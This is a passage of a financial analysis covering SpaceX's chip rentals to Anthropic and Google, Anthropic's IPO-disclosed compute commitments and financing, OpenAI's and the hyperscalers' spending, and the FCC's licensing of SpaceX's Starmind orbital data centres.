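The headline value of SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google was about $75 billion, which is what the two would pay at June prices if they stayed to the end. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales from cloud agreements signed that quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That figure most likely includes only the fees that customers could not avoid by giving notice. Cape Fear Advisors had estimated that the published terms committed Anthropic and Google to at most about $9 billion, so SpaceX may have signed other contracts, or enlarged Anthropic's, before the end of June.

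### Price per chip-hour

On the published terms, the prices per chip-hour are:

- Anthropic, June terms: $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 ÷ 730 = $5.27
- Google: $920 million ÷ 110,000 ÷ 730 = $11.46

Google is paying more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic. Anthropic's fee covers the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 and more than 100,000 at Colossus 2. Some early reports implied that it covered only Colossus 1, which would put Anthropic's price at $7.78 and make the gap smaller.

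The most likely explanation is that Google is getting newer chips. Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and GB200s, and its power supply suggests that most are of the two older kinds. Dividing 300 MW by 220,000 chips gives about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server. A rack of 72 GB300s, which are closely related to the GB200, draws about 1.9 kilowatts per chip before cooling.

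The mixture of chips could account for the whole gap. If Anthropic pays Google's price, $11.46 an hour, for its 105,000 or so chips at Colossus 2, they would cost $878 million a month. That would leave $372 million for the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, or about $2.30 per chip-hour, which is a plausible price for chips of the H100's generation. This is only a rough illustration, since some of the chips at Colossus 1 are newer and SpaceX has not published separate prices for the two sites.

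SpaceX has described Google's chips only as Nvidia GPUs. Bloomberg used the H200 to estimate that they would need well over 100 MW, but it did not report that Google had ordered H200s. If they were H200s, Google would be paying twice Anthropic's average price for chips older than many of Anthropic's. The price would be easier to understand if they were GB300s, which would need more than 200 MW in total.

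Other differences between the contracts may also have affected the price:

- **Volume.** Anthropic took about three times as many chips as Google and could probably negotiate a discount.
- **Readiness.** Most of Anthropic's chips were already running. SpaceX had until the end of September to provide Google's, and may have had to buy and install many of them.
- **Delivery risk.** Google could leave if SpaceX was late, and SpaceX may have charged more for accepting that condition.
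- **Timing.** Google signed a month after Anthropic, during a severe shortage.

Differences in what the fees cover are less likely to matter much. robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a description of Anthropic's deal as including processors, storage and fast networking, much like the equipment in Google's. Counting the chips differently in each contract could in principle produce a gap of this size, because Nvidia sells the GB200 as a module with two GPUs, but SpaceX used the same term, "NVIDIA GPUs", for both.

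The price per chip is harder to work out for the October terms because they don't give a number of chips. At $5.27 per chip per hour, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 806,000 chips. At $11.46, it would pay for only about 371,000, not many more than Anthropic was already renting in June. The number is probably somewhere in between. SpaceX had 1.4 GW of computing capacity in the summer, and if the additional chips were of the newer kind, 806,000 would need about all of it, leaving nothing for Google or Grok. Unless SpaceX has expanded very quickly since then, Anthropic's average price has gone up.

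Even the June price was high compared with the cost of building, because it included a premium for chips that were already running. The 325,000 chips would need roughly 500 MW, and a data centre of that size would cost $20 billion to $25 billion at the IEA's estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's rent of $15 billion a year would let SpaceX recover that cost in 16 to 20 months, before electricity and other running costs.

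### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

xAI had tried to catch up with OpenAI by acquiring more chips faster, and ended up with more than Grok's users needed. In its prospectus, SpaceX called the deal with Anthropic a way to "monetize unused compute capacity".

By then xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. That left Colossus 1 mainly with work that other sites could handle, so SpaceX could give up the whole building without stopping its most important project.

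Technical difficulties may also have contributed to SpaceX's decision to rent out Colossus 1. The site's mixture of chips is awkward for a large training run because the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest. It suits inference much better, since each request can go to whichever chip is free. The site was therefore probably worth more to Anthropic, which was short of chips to serve its users, than to a lab that mainly wanted to train a new model. SpaceX has attributed the rentals to its surplus of chips rather than to any fault in the site.

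SpaceX also needed the money. Its AI business had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026). At the full June rate, Anthropic's rent alone would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter. Much of this would be a gain, because SpaceX had already bought the chips and would have had most of the costs even if the chips had sat idle.

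For its stock-market listing, SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or about $75 billion in total (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It was asking investors to value it largely as an AI company, so it was especially useful that two of the best-known AI companies had signed contracts with it in the six weeks before the sale.

Such contracts can affect what investors think a company is worth. On 4 June, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his public valuations of companies, doubled his long-term target for SpaceX's annual AI revenue to $160 billion. His reasons included SpaceX's stated ambitions, the option to buy Cursor and "the indications in the prospectus". Cape Fear Advisors objected that Damodaran's target was for AI products and services sold to businesses, whereas Anthropic and Google were renting chips. A company can lease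 out its data centres without having a competitive model, and may do so because it lacks one.

SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it had "sufficient capacity to provide compute for our own AI models" and for its customers, according to Askhoma's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, a copy of a WIRED report. It called using its capacity for both a "dual monetization strategy" and expected to sign more contracts of this kind. It also said that it rented only "excess capacity" to a few customers and could take it back for its own projects.

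The "excess" capacity was large. SpaceX put the two Colossus sites at about 1 GW in its prospectus, and Anthropic's 325,000 chips would use about half of that. A lab that expected to need all its chips for its own models within a year would not normally rent out half of them. But SpaceX's capacity grew from 0.4 GW in mid-2025 to 1.4 GW a year later, so it could rent out a great deal and still have more for Grok than before.

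### Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue

On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, asked whether SpaceX had considered publishing its agreements with Anthropic in full. A company selling shares does not usually have to publish contracts it signs in the ordinary course of business, but there is an exception for any contract on which the business is "substantially dependent".

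SpaceX replied on 1 June that the exception did not apply. It said that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It also argued that it could hardly depend on an arrangement that either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

The first argument gained some support four days after the letter, when Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips at twice Anthropic's price. However, Google wanted only a third as many chips as Anthropic had, and probably newer ones, so its contract does not show that SpaceX could have found a new tenant for Colossus 1 on the same terms.

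The second argument seems to confuse a customer's right to leave with the effect its departure would have on SpaceX. A shop that makes a third of its sales to one customer depends on that customer even more if it can leave with three months' notice. SpaceX had a legal test in mind, and the SEC may accept its reading, but the short notice period gives investors a reason for concern.

The rent quickly became important to SpaceX. In the second quarter, its cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion, or 62% of the AI business's $2.56 billion in revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* overstates the share by saying that the AI money came "almost entirely" from renting out GPUs. The rent did account for most of the growth, since AI revenue had risen by only about $1.8 billion in a year.

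SpaceX did not name its largest tenant in its results, but reported that a "Customer B" had supplied 19.5% of the whole company's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic. The figures fit:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's revenue | $7.8 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Customer B's share | 19.5% | 34.5% |
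| Customer B's payments | About $1.5 billion | About $5.0 billion |

In the second quarter, Customer B's payments were about 60% of two months' rent at the full June rate, consistent with a contract that began in May at a reduced fee. In the third quarter, they averaged about $1.7 billion a month, between the June and October rates. These payments also confirm that Anthropic was renting more than the June contract covered well before it published the new terms. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its third-quarter spending on short-term compute at $5.0 billion. That figure may not measure exactly the same thing as Customer B's payments for the quarter, but such a close match would be a remarkable coincidence if Customer B were another company.

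Customer B accounted for about half of the increase in SpaceX's revenue between the two quarters. SpaceX then reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to its AI business.

Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue is likely to rise again. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's revenue if its other sales stay at their third-quarter level. Including Google's full fee lowers that share to about 43%. In August SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said that $100 billion in annualised revenue was within reach by December. The two contracts together would be worth $48 billion a year, nearly half of that amount.

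SpaceX's claim in June that it could easily find other tenants therefore matters much more now than it did then. The claim would probably hold if Anthropic moved to its own new data centres while compute was still scarce, although few other companies can afford $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic left because demand for AI had fallen, SpaceX would have to find tenants for hundreds of thousands of ageing chips while other providers were trying to do the same.

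## Autumn 2026: what company filings show about commitments and financing

Anthropic has many commitments besides its rent to SpaceX. In October 2026 it applied to sell shares to the public and described its compute contracts in a registration statement, the document an American company files with the SEC before a listing. It left some totals blank in the first version and added them in amendments on 2 and 10 November. Anthropic reported purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion in the second amendment, up from $895.4 billion in the first, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

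That is about 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. But the payments run until 2045, and Anthropic can avoid some of them.

### What the total contains

The firmest part is minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates at $276.2 billion, or 31% of the November 2 total. Once the suppliers deliver the capacity, Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use it. For example, if Anthropic has used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it must still pay the remaining $20 billion of the minimum.

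The cancellation terms in the table come mainly from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
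| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| Anthropic Direct leases | $125.2 billion | Five years | — |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Lambda | At least $34.9 billion | — | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda cannot lease its site |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | — |

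Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan to lease chips in data centres that partners build and run for it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic began signing agreements under this plan around the end of September, so most of the leases have probably not begun.

Excluding SpaceX, the amounts in the table add up to about $448 billion, half of the total. The rest includes contracts with the chip company AMD and the data centre company Nscale, and long leases on buildings. One lease, for about 401 MW in Kentucky, runs for 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors found it in a filing by the site's owner, TeraWulf, and reports it in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

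About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total is conditional or open to cancellation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some suppliers still lack financing, a site or permits. Nscale, for instance, has promised only its best efforts to obtain financing. These conditions give Anthropic some protection in a slump, because lenders would probably refuse to fund the projects and Anthropic would owe less. They could also leave Anthropic short of capacity during a boom if a supplier's lenders lost confidence.

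Most of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX seems to fall outside this $213.8 billion of conditional payments, even though either side can end the contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that only $4.3 billion of the conditional payments fall due by September 2027, but the rent to SpaceX between the first possible exit dates and that month would be at least $12.4 billion. The same analysis attributes $45.8 billion of that year's payments to the longer-term suppliers. Subtracting the $4.3 billion and the $45.8 billion from the $69.8 billion that Anthropic then expected to pay in the year leaves $19.7 billion, roughly what it would owe SpaceX if it left as soon as it could. The grand total therefore probably includes only the part of SpaceX's rent that Anthropic cannot avoid.

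The payments are heaviest in the late 2020s:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price, mostly for Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this estimate out of the total, which would otherwise exceed $1 trillion.

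### Why the total was $518 billion in September

In September The Information counted $517 billion in deals over 11 months. Reuters, which had seen Anthropic's draft prospectus, reported that the company planned to spend at least $518 billion over ten years, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Another $378 billion in Anthropic contracts remained unsigned in early November. The figures differ mostly because they count different things.

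The October filing fits the September figure of $518 billion quite well. Forlini found $417 billion in contracts and another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs, a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. SpaceX's maximum had risen by $36 billion since the draft, and adding that to the September figure gives $554 billion, which is within the October range. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a single deal signed on 31 December 2025, but it is more likely the sum of many contracts signed after that date, since Anthropic signed its agreements with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026.

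The November total covers almost 20 years, includes leases that have not begun and leaves out the TPU estimate. If Anthropic spreads its payments after 2030 evenly, about $620 billion of the $895.4 billion falls within ten years. That amount would be somewhat higher if payments are larger in the early 2030s, as the end dates of the Google and Microsoft contracts suggest. The remaining gap of about $100 billion probably reflects the new leases and October's contracts, but it can't be reconciled exactly from the published figures.

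### The third quarter of 2026

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on two items, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its long contracts. The other was $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

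Short-term capacity made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. If it cost only 13% more than long-term capacity, the premium would be about $570 million, as large as the operating loss. The extra compute still seems to have been worth buying, because revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter while compute costs rose by $4.3 billion. However, some of that revenue would have come anyway, and the company had other costs to cover.

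Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came mainly from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense even though no cash left the company.

### Why underestimating demand costs more

A lab that buys too little capacity in advance has to turn customers away or rent at short notice from suppliers that know it has few alternatives. 22V Research (2026) puts recent long-term deals with Nscale and Lambda for Nvidia's newest chips at about $16 million per megawatt per year. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX, signed in May, comes to about $30 million per megawatt per year, assuming its 325,000 chips needed an estimated 500 MW. The chips and contracts differ, but the comparison suggests that Anthropic paid nearly twice as much per megawatt to get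 capacity that was already running quickly.

A simple rule shows how much a lab should buy in advance. Let p be the price of short-term capacity divided by the price of long-term capacity. Buying one more chip on a long contract saves p − 1 if the lab turns out to need it, and wastes 1 if it doesn't. The purchase is worthwhile when

chance of needing the chip > 1 ÷ p.

At p = 1.9, the lab should keep buying until the chance of needing the next chip falls to 53%, which means planning for roughly average demand. Dario Amodei described a much more cautious policy in December 2025, saying that Anthropic planned for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which actual growth should exceed about nine times in ten. Under this rule, that policy would make sense only if short-term capacity cost about 11% more than committed capacity.

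The rule assumes that a lab can always rent more compute, but in spring 2026 Anthropic could not, which is a reason to commit to more in advance. The rule also treats each idle chip as a small loss, although enough of them could bankrupt the company, which is a reason to commit to less. Amodei's caution is easier to understand as protection against bankruptcy than as an attempt to minimise average costs.

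Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures buildings and power early but postpones chip orders until it knows more about its needs. 22V Research estimates that a building with power costs about $2 million per megawatt per year, an eighth of the price of a complete service. A lab can therefore spend fairly little to reserve the part that takes longest to build. It would still have to wait for the chips, and scarce memory could make that wait long.

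### A chip-lease vehicle, step by step

Anthropic gets some of its TPUs through a financing vehicle, which had about $35 billion of debt by July 2026. It works as follows:

1. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arrange the loans. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the deal closed, describes two senior layers of about $6 billion and $25 billion and a junior layer of $4.5 billion. Senior lenders have the first claim on the vehicle's money.
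2. The vehicle spends the money on Google's chips, so their sellers receive payment at the start.
3. Anthropic installs the chips in data centres and pays rent to the vehicle.
4. The vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders.
5. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt.

The guarantee makes the loans much easier to sell. Forkast notes that the senior debt is backed by Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's. The arrangement was also meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, although Anthropic still has to pay the rent.

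Suppose Anthropic stops paying while the vehicle still owes $35.5 billion, and the chips sell for $15 billion. All of that goes to the senior lenders, who are owed $31 billion. Broadcom pays them the remaining $16 billion, so they lose nothing. The junior lenders lose all $4.5 billion they are owed. If the chips sold for nothing, Broadcom would pay its full $29 billion and the senior lenders would lose $2 billion. The vehicle's owners would lose their investment in either case.

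This example assumes that Broadcom makes up any shortfall on the senior debt. Augment calls Broadcom's promise "residual-value support", which may cover a fall in the value of the chips but not missed rent. The two tend to happen together, because a slump that left Anthropic unable to pay rent would also lower the price of used TPUs.

Broadcom could also lose money as a lender. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent. The interest is 9% a year, and Anthropic adds it to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If the interest compounds annually, every $1 billion of rent that Anthropic postpones for five years becomes a debt of $1.54 billion. The loans help Anthropic until new chips earn enough to cover their rent, but Broadcom is owed the most if they never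 do.

Smaller suppliers are more exposed to Anthropic relative to their size. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue. The commitment was about 23 times revenue for Nscale, 39% for Akamai and Broadcom, 4.1% for Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. The large cloud companies could survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but Nscale might well not. Amazon would lose more as an investor than as a supplier, since it values its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, over twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it.

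### Can Anthropic pay?

The closest published figure to a bill for 2027 is the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. If a share s of revenue pays for it, and revenue grows by a factor g each quarter from $17.0 billion, then

17.0 × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴) = 70.7 ÷ s.

| Share of revenue spent on these commitments | Revenue needed in the year | Growth needed each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $71 billion | 2% |
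| 58%, as in the third quarter | $122 billion | 25% |
| 48%, as in the second quarter | $147 billion | 34% |
| 40% | $177 billion | 42% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and growth could slow considerably while still keeping compute at 58% of revenue. If quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would bring in almost exactly the $122 billion it needs over four quarters. Cape Fear Advisors gives two scenarios for revenue over the same period, $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing and $193.6 billion if it stays at 47%. The commitments would take 87% of revenue in the first scenario and 37% in the second.

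The bill could also exceed $70.7 billion. If that figure includes only the rent that Anthropic cannot avoid paying SpaceX, keeping those chips until September would add $12 billion to $19 billion. Any new contracts would add more.

Anthropic has enough money to survive a bad year. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November, for a total of about $213 billion. If its revenue stopped growing and its other costs, excluding the donation charges, stayed at about $23 billion a year, its shortfall would be about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion a year after that, as its commitments rose. The $213 billion would last until about the spring of 2030, or longer if the conditional contracts lapsed.

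Suppliers have offered Anthropic more money, but some of it may be hard to get in a slump. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion through 2030, and Amazon up to $15 billion as capacity milestones are met. Google can delay payments tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses those targets, which is when Anthropic would be most likely to need the money.

Anthropic's commitments become harder to meet after 2027, when payments average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, the company would need about $202 billion a year in revenue, three times its third-quarter rate. It has grown much faster than that before, but from a far smaller base.

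### OpenAI

OpenAI's commitments are known mainly from announcements, which often don't distinguish minimum commitments from maximum ones. By October 2025, OpenAI had agreed to or planned $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending. Contracts announced that year with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave came to about $610 billion, so other agreements and plans made up more than half of the $1.4 trillion.

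OpenAI has since scaled back some of its plans and expanded others. It accepted a smaller investment from Nvidia and dropped the expansion at Abilene, but enlarged its Amazon contract and leased a 10 GW campus. These changes are not a general retreat, but they show that announced totals are a poor predictor of what a lab will finally pay.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to a summary by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. About half of its costs were payments to Microsoft. OpenAI lost about $1.60 for each dollar of revenue, compared with 4 cents at Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. Much of that difference arises because the figures cover different periods, since Anthropic was spending about twice its revenue on compute in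 the first half of 2025.

OpenAI grew quickly in 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months by the end of November. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months do not establish a lasting slowdown, but they matter because OpenAI has committed to such large payments. Its contract with Oracle alone averages over $60 billion a year. OpenAI does not owe that much yet because Oracle has built only a small part of the capacity. Over the next few years, OpenAI's payments will grow along with its computing power, which should help it earn the revenue to make them.

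### The hyperscalers' spending

Google expects to invest $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. That $100 billion increase is more than the total Anthropic has committed to pay in the year to September 2027. Google also no longer relies only on its earnings. In June it announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

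Sean reports that Amazon had committed to $165 billion in leases that had not started, and that AWS had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's minimum commitment accounts for about 19% of that backlog. The backlog is a better guide to what customers have promised than to how many independent customers want the capacity. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

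### Are the companies building too much?

Concern about labs' compute commitments rests largely on a mismatch between what labs owe and what customers owe them. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised payments for up to 20 years, but its customers can leave at any time. Usage fees made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers can cut their usage overnight. Anthropic added less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, partly because contractual discounts and lower prices for new models reduced revenue by about $600 million.

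Several companies may also be building for the same customers. C.C. Wei of TSMC said that his customers' forecasts could not all come true. If two labs each build capacity for the same business and only one wins it, half of that capacity will need another user.

There are some signs that lenders are becoming more careful. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He has a strong interest in the matter because SpaceX competes with many of those companies for tenants. But Anthropic also warned investors that some of its suppliers could lose their financing. Lenders' refusals can stop unnecessary projects as well as useful ones.

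The price of capacity is the best evidence against a surplus. Companies with idle data centres would have had to cut prices, yet Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute that cost more than its long-term contracts. Google could not meet all its customers' demand in the same quarter. 22V Research argues that growing use of AI agents could more than make up for falling prices per token. Shortages of chips and memory also make it difficult to build a large surplus before 2028, whatever the companies have announced.

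These prices show that capacity is scarce in 2026, but they are a poor guide to 2029. Anthropic's payments are heaviest between late 2027 and 2030, when new chip and memory factories should be reaching full output and many of the data centres now under construction should be open. More supply would lower the price of compute, including for competitors that had not signed long contracts at today's prices. Anthropic would then need enough paid work to keep its chips busy, even as customers expected to pay less for each task.

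The companies are therefore probably building too little for the next year and may be building too much for the end of the decade. Anthropic's revenue in 2027 should give an early indication. If it grows by about 25% a quarter, Anthropic can meet its commitments without spending a larger share of revenue on them. If growth falls well below that for several quarters, the conditional contracts will be the easiest to cut, and suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda will be affected before Google or Amazon.

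## November and December 2026: the licence for orbital data centres and their cost

On 25 November 2026, the FCC licensed SpaceX to deploy up to one million satellites for Starmind, its constellation of orbital data centres. It was the first American authorisation of this kind. Data centres in orbit could begin adding to the supply of compute between late 2027 and the end of 2030, when Anthropic's compute payments are heaviest.

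### What the FCC approved

The FCC's Space Bureau, the staff office responsible for satellites, issued the order on the commissioners' behalf. According to *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026), the satellites may fly in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX had asked to fly them as high as 2,000 kilometres. Most data will travel by laser, partly through Starlink, so the licence covers radio only as a backup for emergency tracking and control.

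The bureau accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only below 600 kilometres, so for now SpaceX can use only the two lowest of its six bands. It must submit a final plan before it sends anything to the other four. This condition affects every satellite in the example layout SpaceX described in March, which had 998,240 satellites in four groups between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. The FCC later asked whether SpaceX wanted this exact arrangement. The order grants the application in part and defers the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026).

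SpaceX had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, which exist mainly to stop companies from holding frequencies they don't use. SpaceX argued that its backup radios would not interfere with other operators or shut them out. The bureau set deadlines anyway, but generous ones:

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites required | Average added per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
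| 2033 | 1 | — |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

Missing any of these deadlines would void the licence, Riley reports. The first is easy to meet because one working satellite is enough to keep the licence until November 2035. The later ones require far more than SpaceX has ever done. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) quotes a report in The Independent that Starlink has about 11,000 satellites. The last deadline implies that SpaceX would have to add that many every 16 days.

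The FCC's rules set no limit on the size of a constellation, so the figure of one million satellites is the number SpaceX requested, not a finding that it can build that many. Nor does the licence show that Starmind will work, that SpaceX can afford it or that AI labs will rent it. SpaceX also needs separate launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration.

### The objections

Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS) all asked the FCC to refuse the application. Amazon called it "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Amazon and Viasat both compete with Starlink in satellite internet, and Amazon also sells cloud computing on the ground. The AAS represents astronomers, who have no competing business but need a dark sky for their telescopes.

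The bureau rejected all three petitions. It found that Starmind "serves the public interest" and dismissed matters outside its authority, including environmental concerns, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). The public-interest finding is weaker than it sounds because the FCC weighed the constellation's benefits without considering some of its main drawbacks.

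In March, SpaceX had dismissed the environmental and sustainability concerns as "baseless fearmongering". The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026), which commented on the application, quoted the phrase in its reply. Legal precedent favoured SpaceX, because in 2024 a federal appeals court had upheld the FCC's licence for an earlier SpaceX system. The court rejected the International Dark-Sky Association's argument that the FCC should have carried out an environmental review first, in an opinion by Judge Rao (2024).

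#### Collisions

FCC rules normally require an operator to bring a satellite down within five years of the end of its working life. Below about 600 kilometres, the thin upper atmosphere usually slows a dead satellite enough to bring it down in that time. Drag weakens quickly with height, so a satellite that fails at 1,000 kilometres can stay up far longer.

SpaceX therefore has to keep control of nearly every satellite in the higher bands. If it lost control of 1% of a million, 10,000 dead satellites would be unable to move out of the way, almost as many satellites as Starlink has in total today. They would also be large targets. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives each one a span of 70 to 75 metres. The big panels would catch more drag for their weight than most satellites do, which would help to bring them down sooner.

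Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, told the Associated Press that the result could be "a cascading set of space junk collisions", in which fragments from each crash cause more crashes. SpaceX says Starmind will build on the disposal methods it already uses for Starlink, according to Space Coast Daily's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Build and Launch Space-Based Massive Solar-Powered Orbital Data* (2026). Starlink has a good disposal record, but nearly all its satellites fly below 600 kilometres, where atmospheric drag brings down failed ones. The bureau seems to have chosen the right cutoff.

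The most useful orbits may also become crowded. Several companies want the dawn-dusk orbits, where sunlight is almost constant. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) cites a list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centres. The list comes from the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space. Five of the nine are American and need FCC approval, and only SpaceX has it so far. Satellite operators have to coordinate manoeuvres with other companies and across countries. SpaceX's first Starmind satellites, for example, will fly just below some Canadian ones (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*).

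#### The atmosphere

A satellite that burns up on re-entry leaves metal particles in the upper atmosphere, and researchers are still working out how these affect ozone and temperature. If Starmind's million satellites lasted five years each, about 200,000 would re-enter every year, or about 430,000 tonnes at a little over two tonnes each. SpaceX was launching around 2,500 tons a year in mid-2026, so today's re-entries are a poor guide to the effects of Starmind's.

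SpaceX asked for permission to retire some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of burning them up. This would reduce pollution, but a disposal orbit around the Earth leaves the satellite in space as a possible hazard, and one around the Sun takes a lot of fuel to reach. The bureau put off its decision because SpaceX had not supplied enough information.

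The Secure World Foundation had asked the FCC for a technical review that would cover launches and re-entries as well as radio interference. Grossman, citing the Washington Post, reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects. The FCC says it has no authority over those effects, so a better environmental case would probably not have changed the outcome.

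#### Brightness

The AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision. It objects that Starmind's satellites would be more numerous than existing ones, larger and therefore brighter, and visible for longer each night.

A higher satellite disrupts astronomy for more of the night because it stays in sunlight longer after sunset. A satellite is bright when it is in sunlight and the ground below is dark. One directly overhead at 500 kilometres stays in sunlight until the Sun is about 22 degrees below the horizon, and one at 1,000 kilometres until the Sun is about 30 degrees below. The sky is fully dark at 18 degrees, so both are still bright after astronomers have started observing.

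The satellites would also cause problems for infrared telescopes, because each AI1 satellite must radiate up to 150 kilowatts of heat as infrared light. It emits this light even in the Earth's shadow, and a dark coating would not stop it. SpaceX can turn the radiator away from a telescope, but a million satellites would be visible from every observatory in the world.

The bureau ruled that infrared brightness has nothing to do with a radio licence. The AAS argued that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The FCC had made a similar ruling in July, when it approved Eärendil-1, a test satellite with a mirror for reflecting sunlight onto the ground at night. Randolph (2026), in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*, reported that the July ruling left no one responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites. The FCC may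 well be right about its own powers, but if so, only Congress can fill that gap.

### Starship and the first launch

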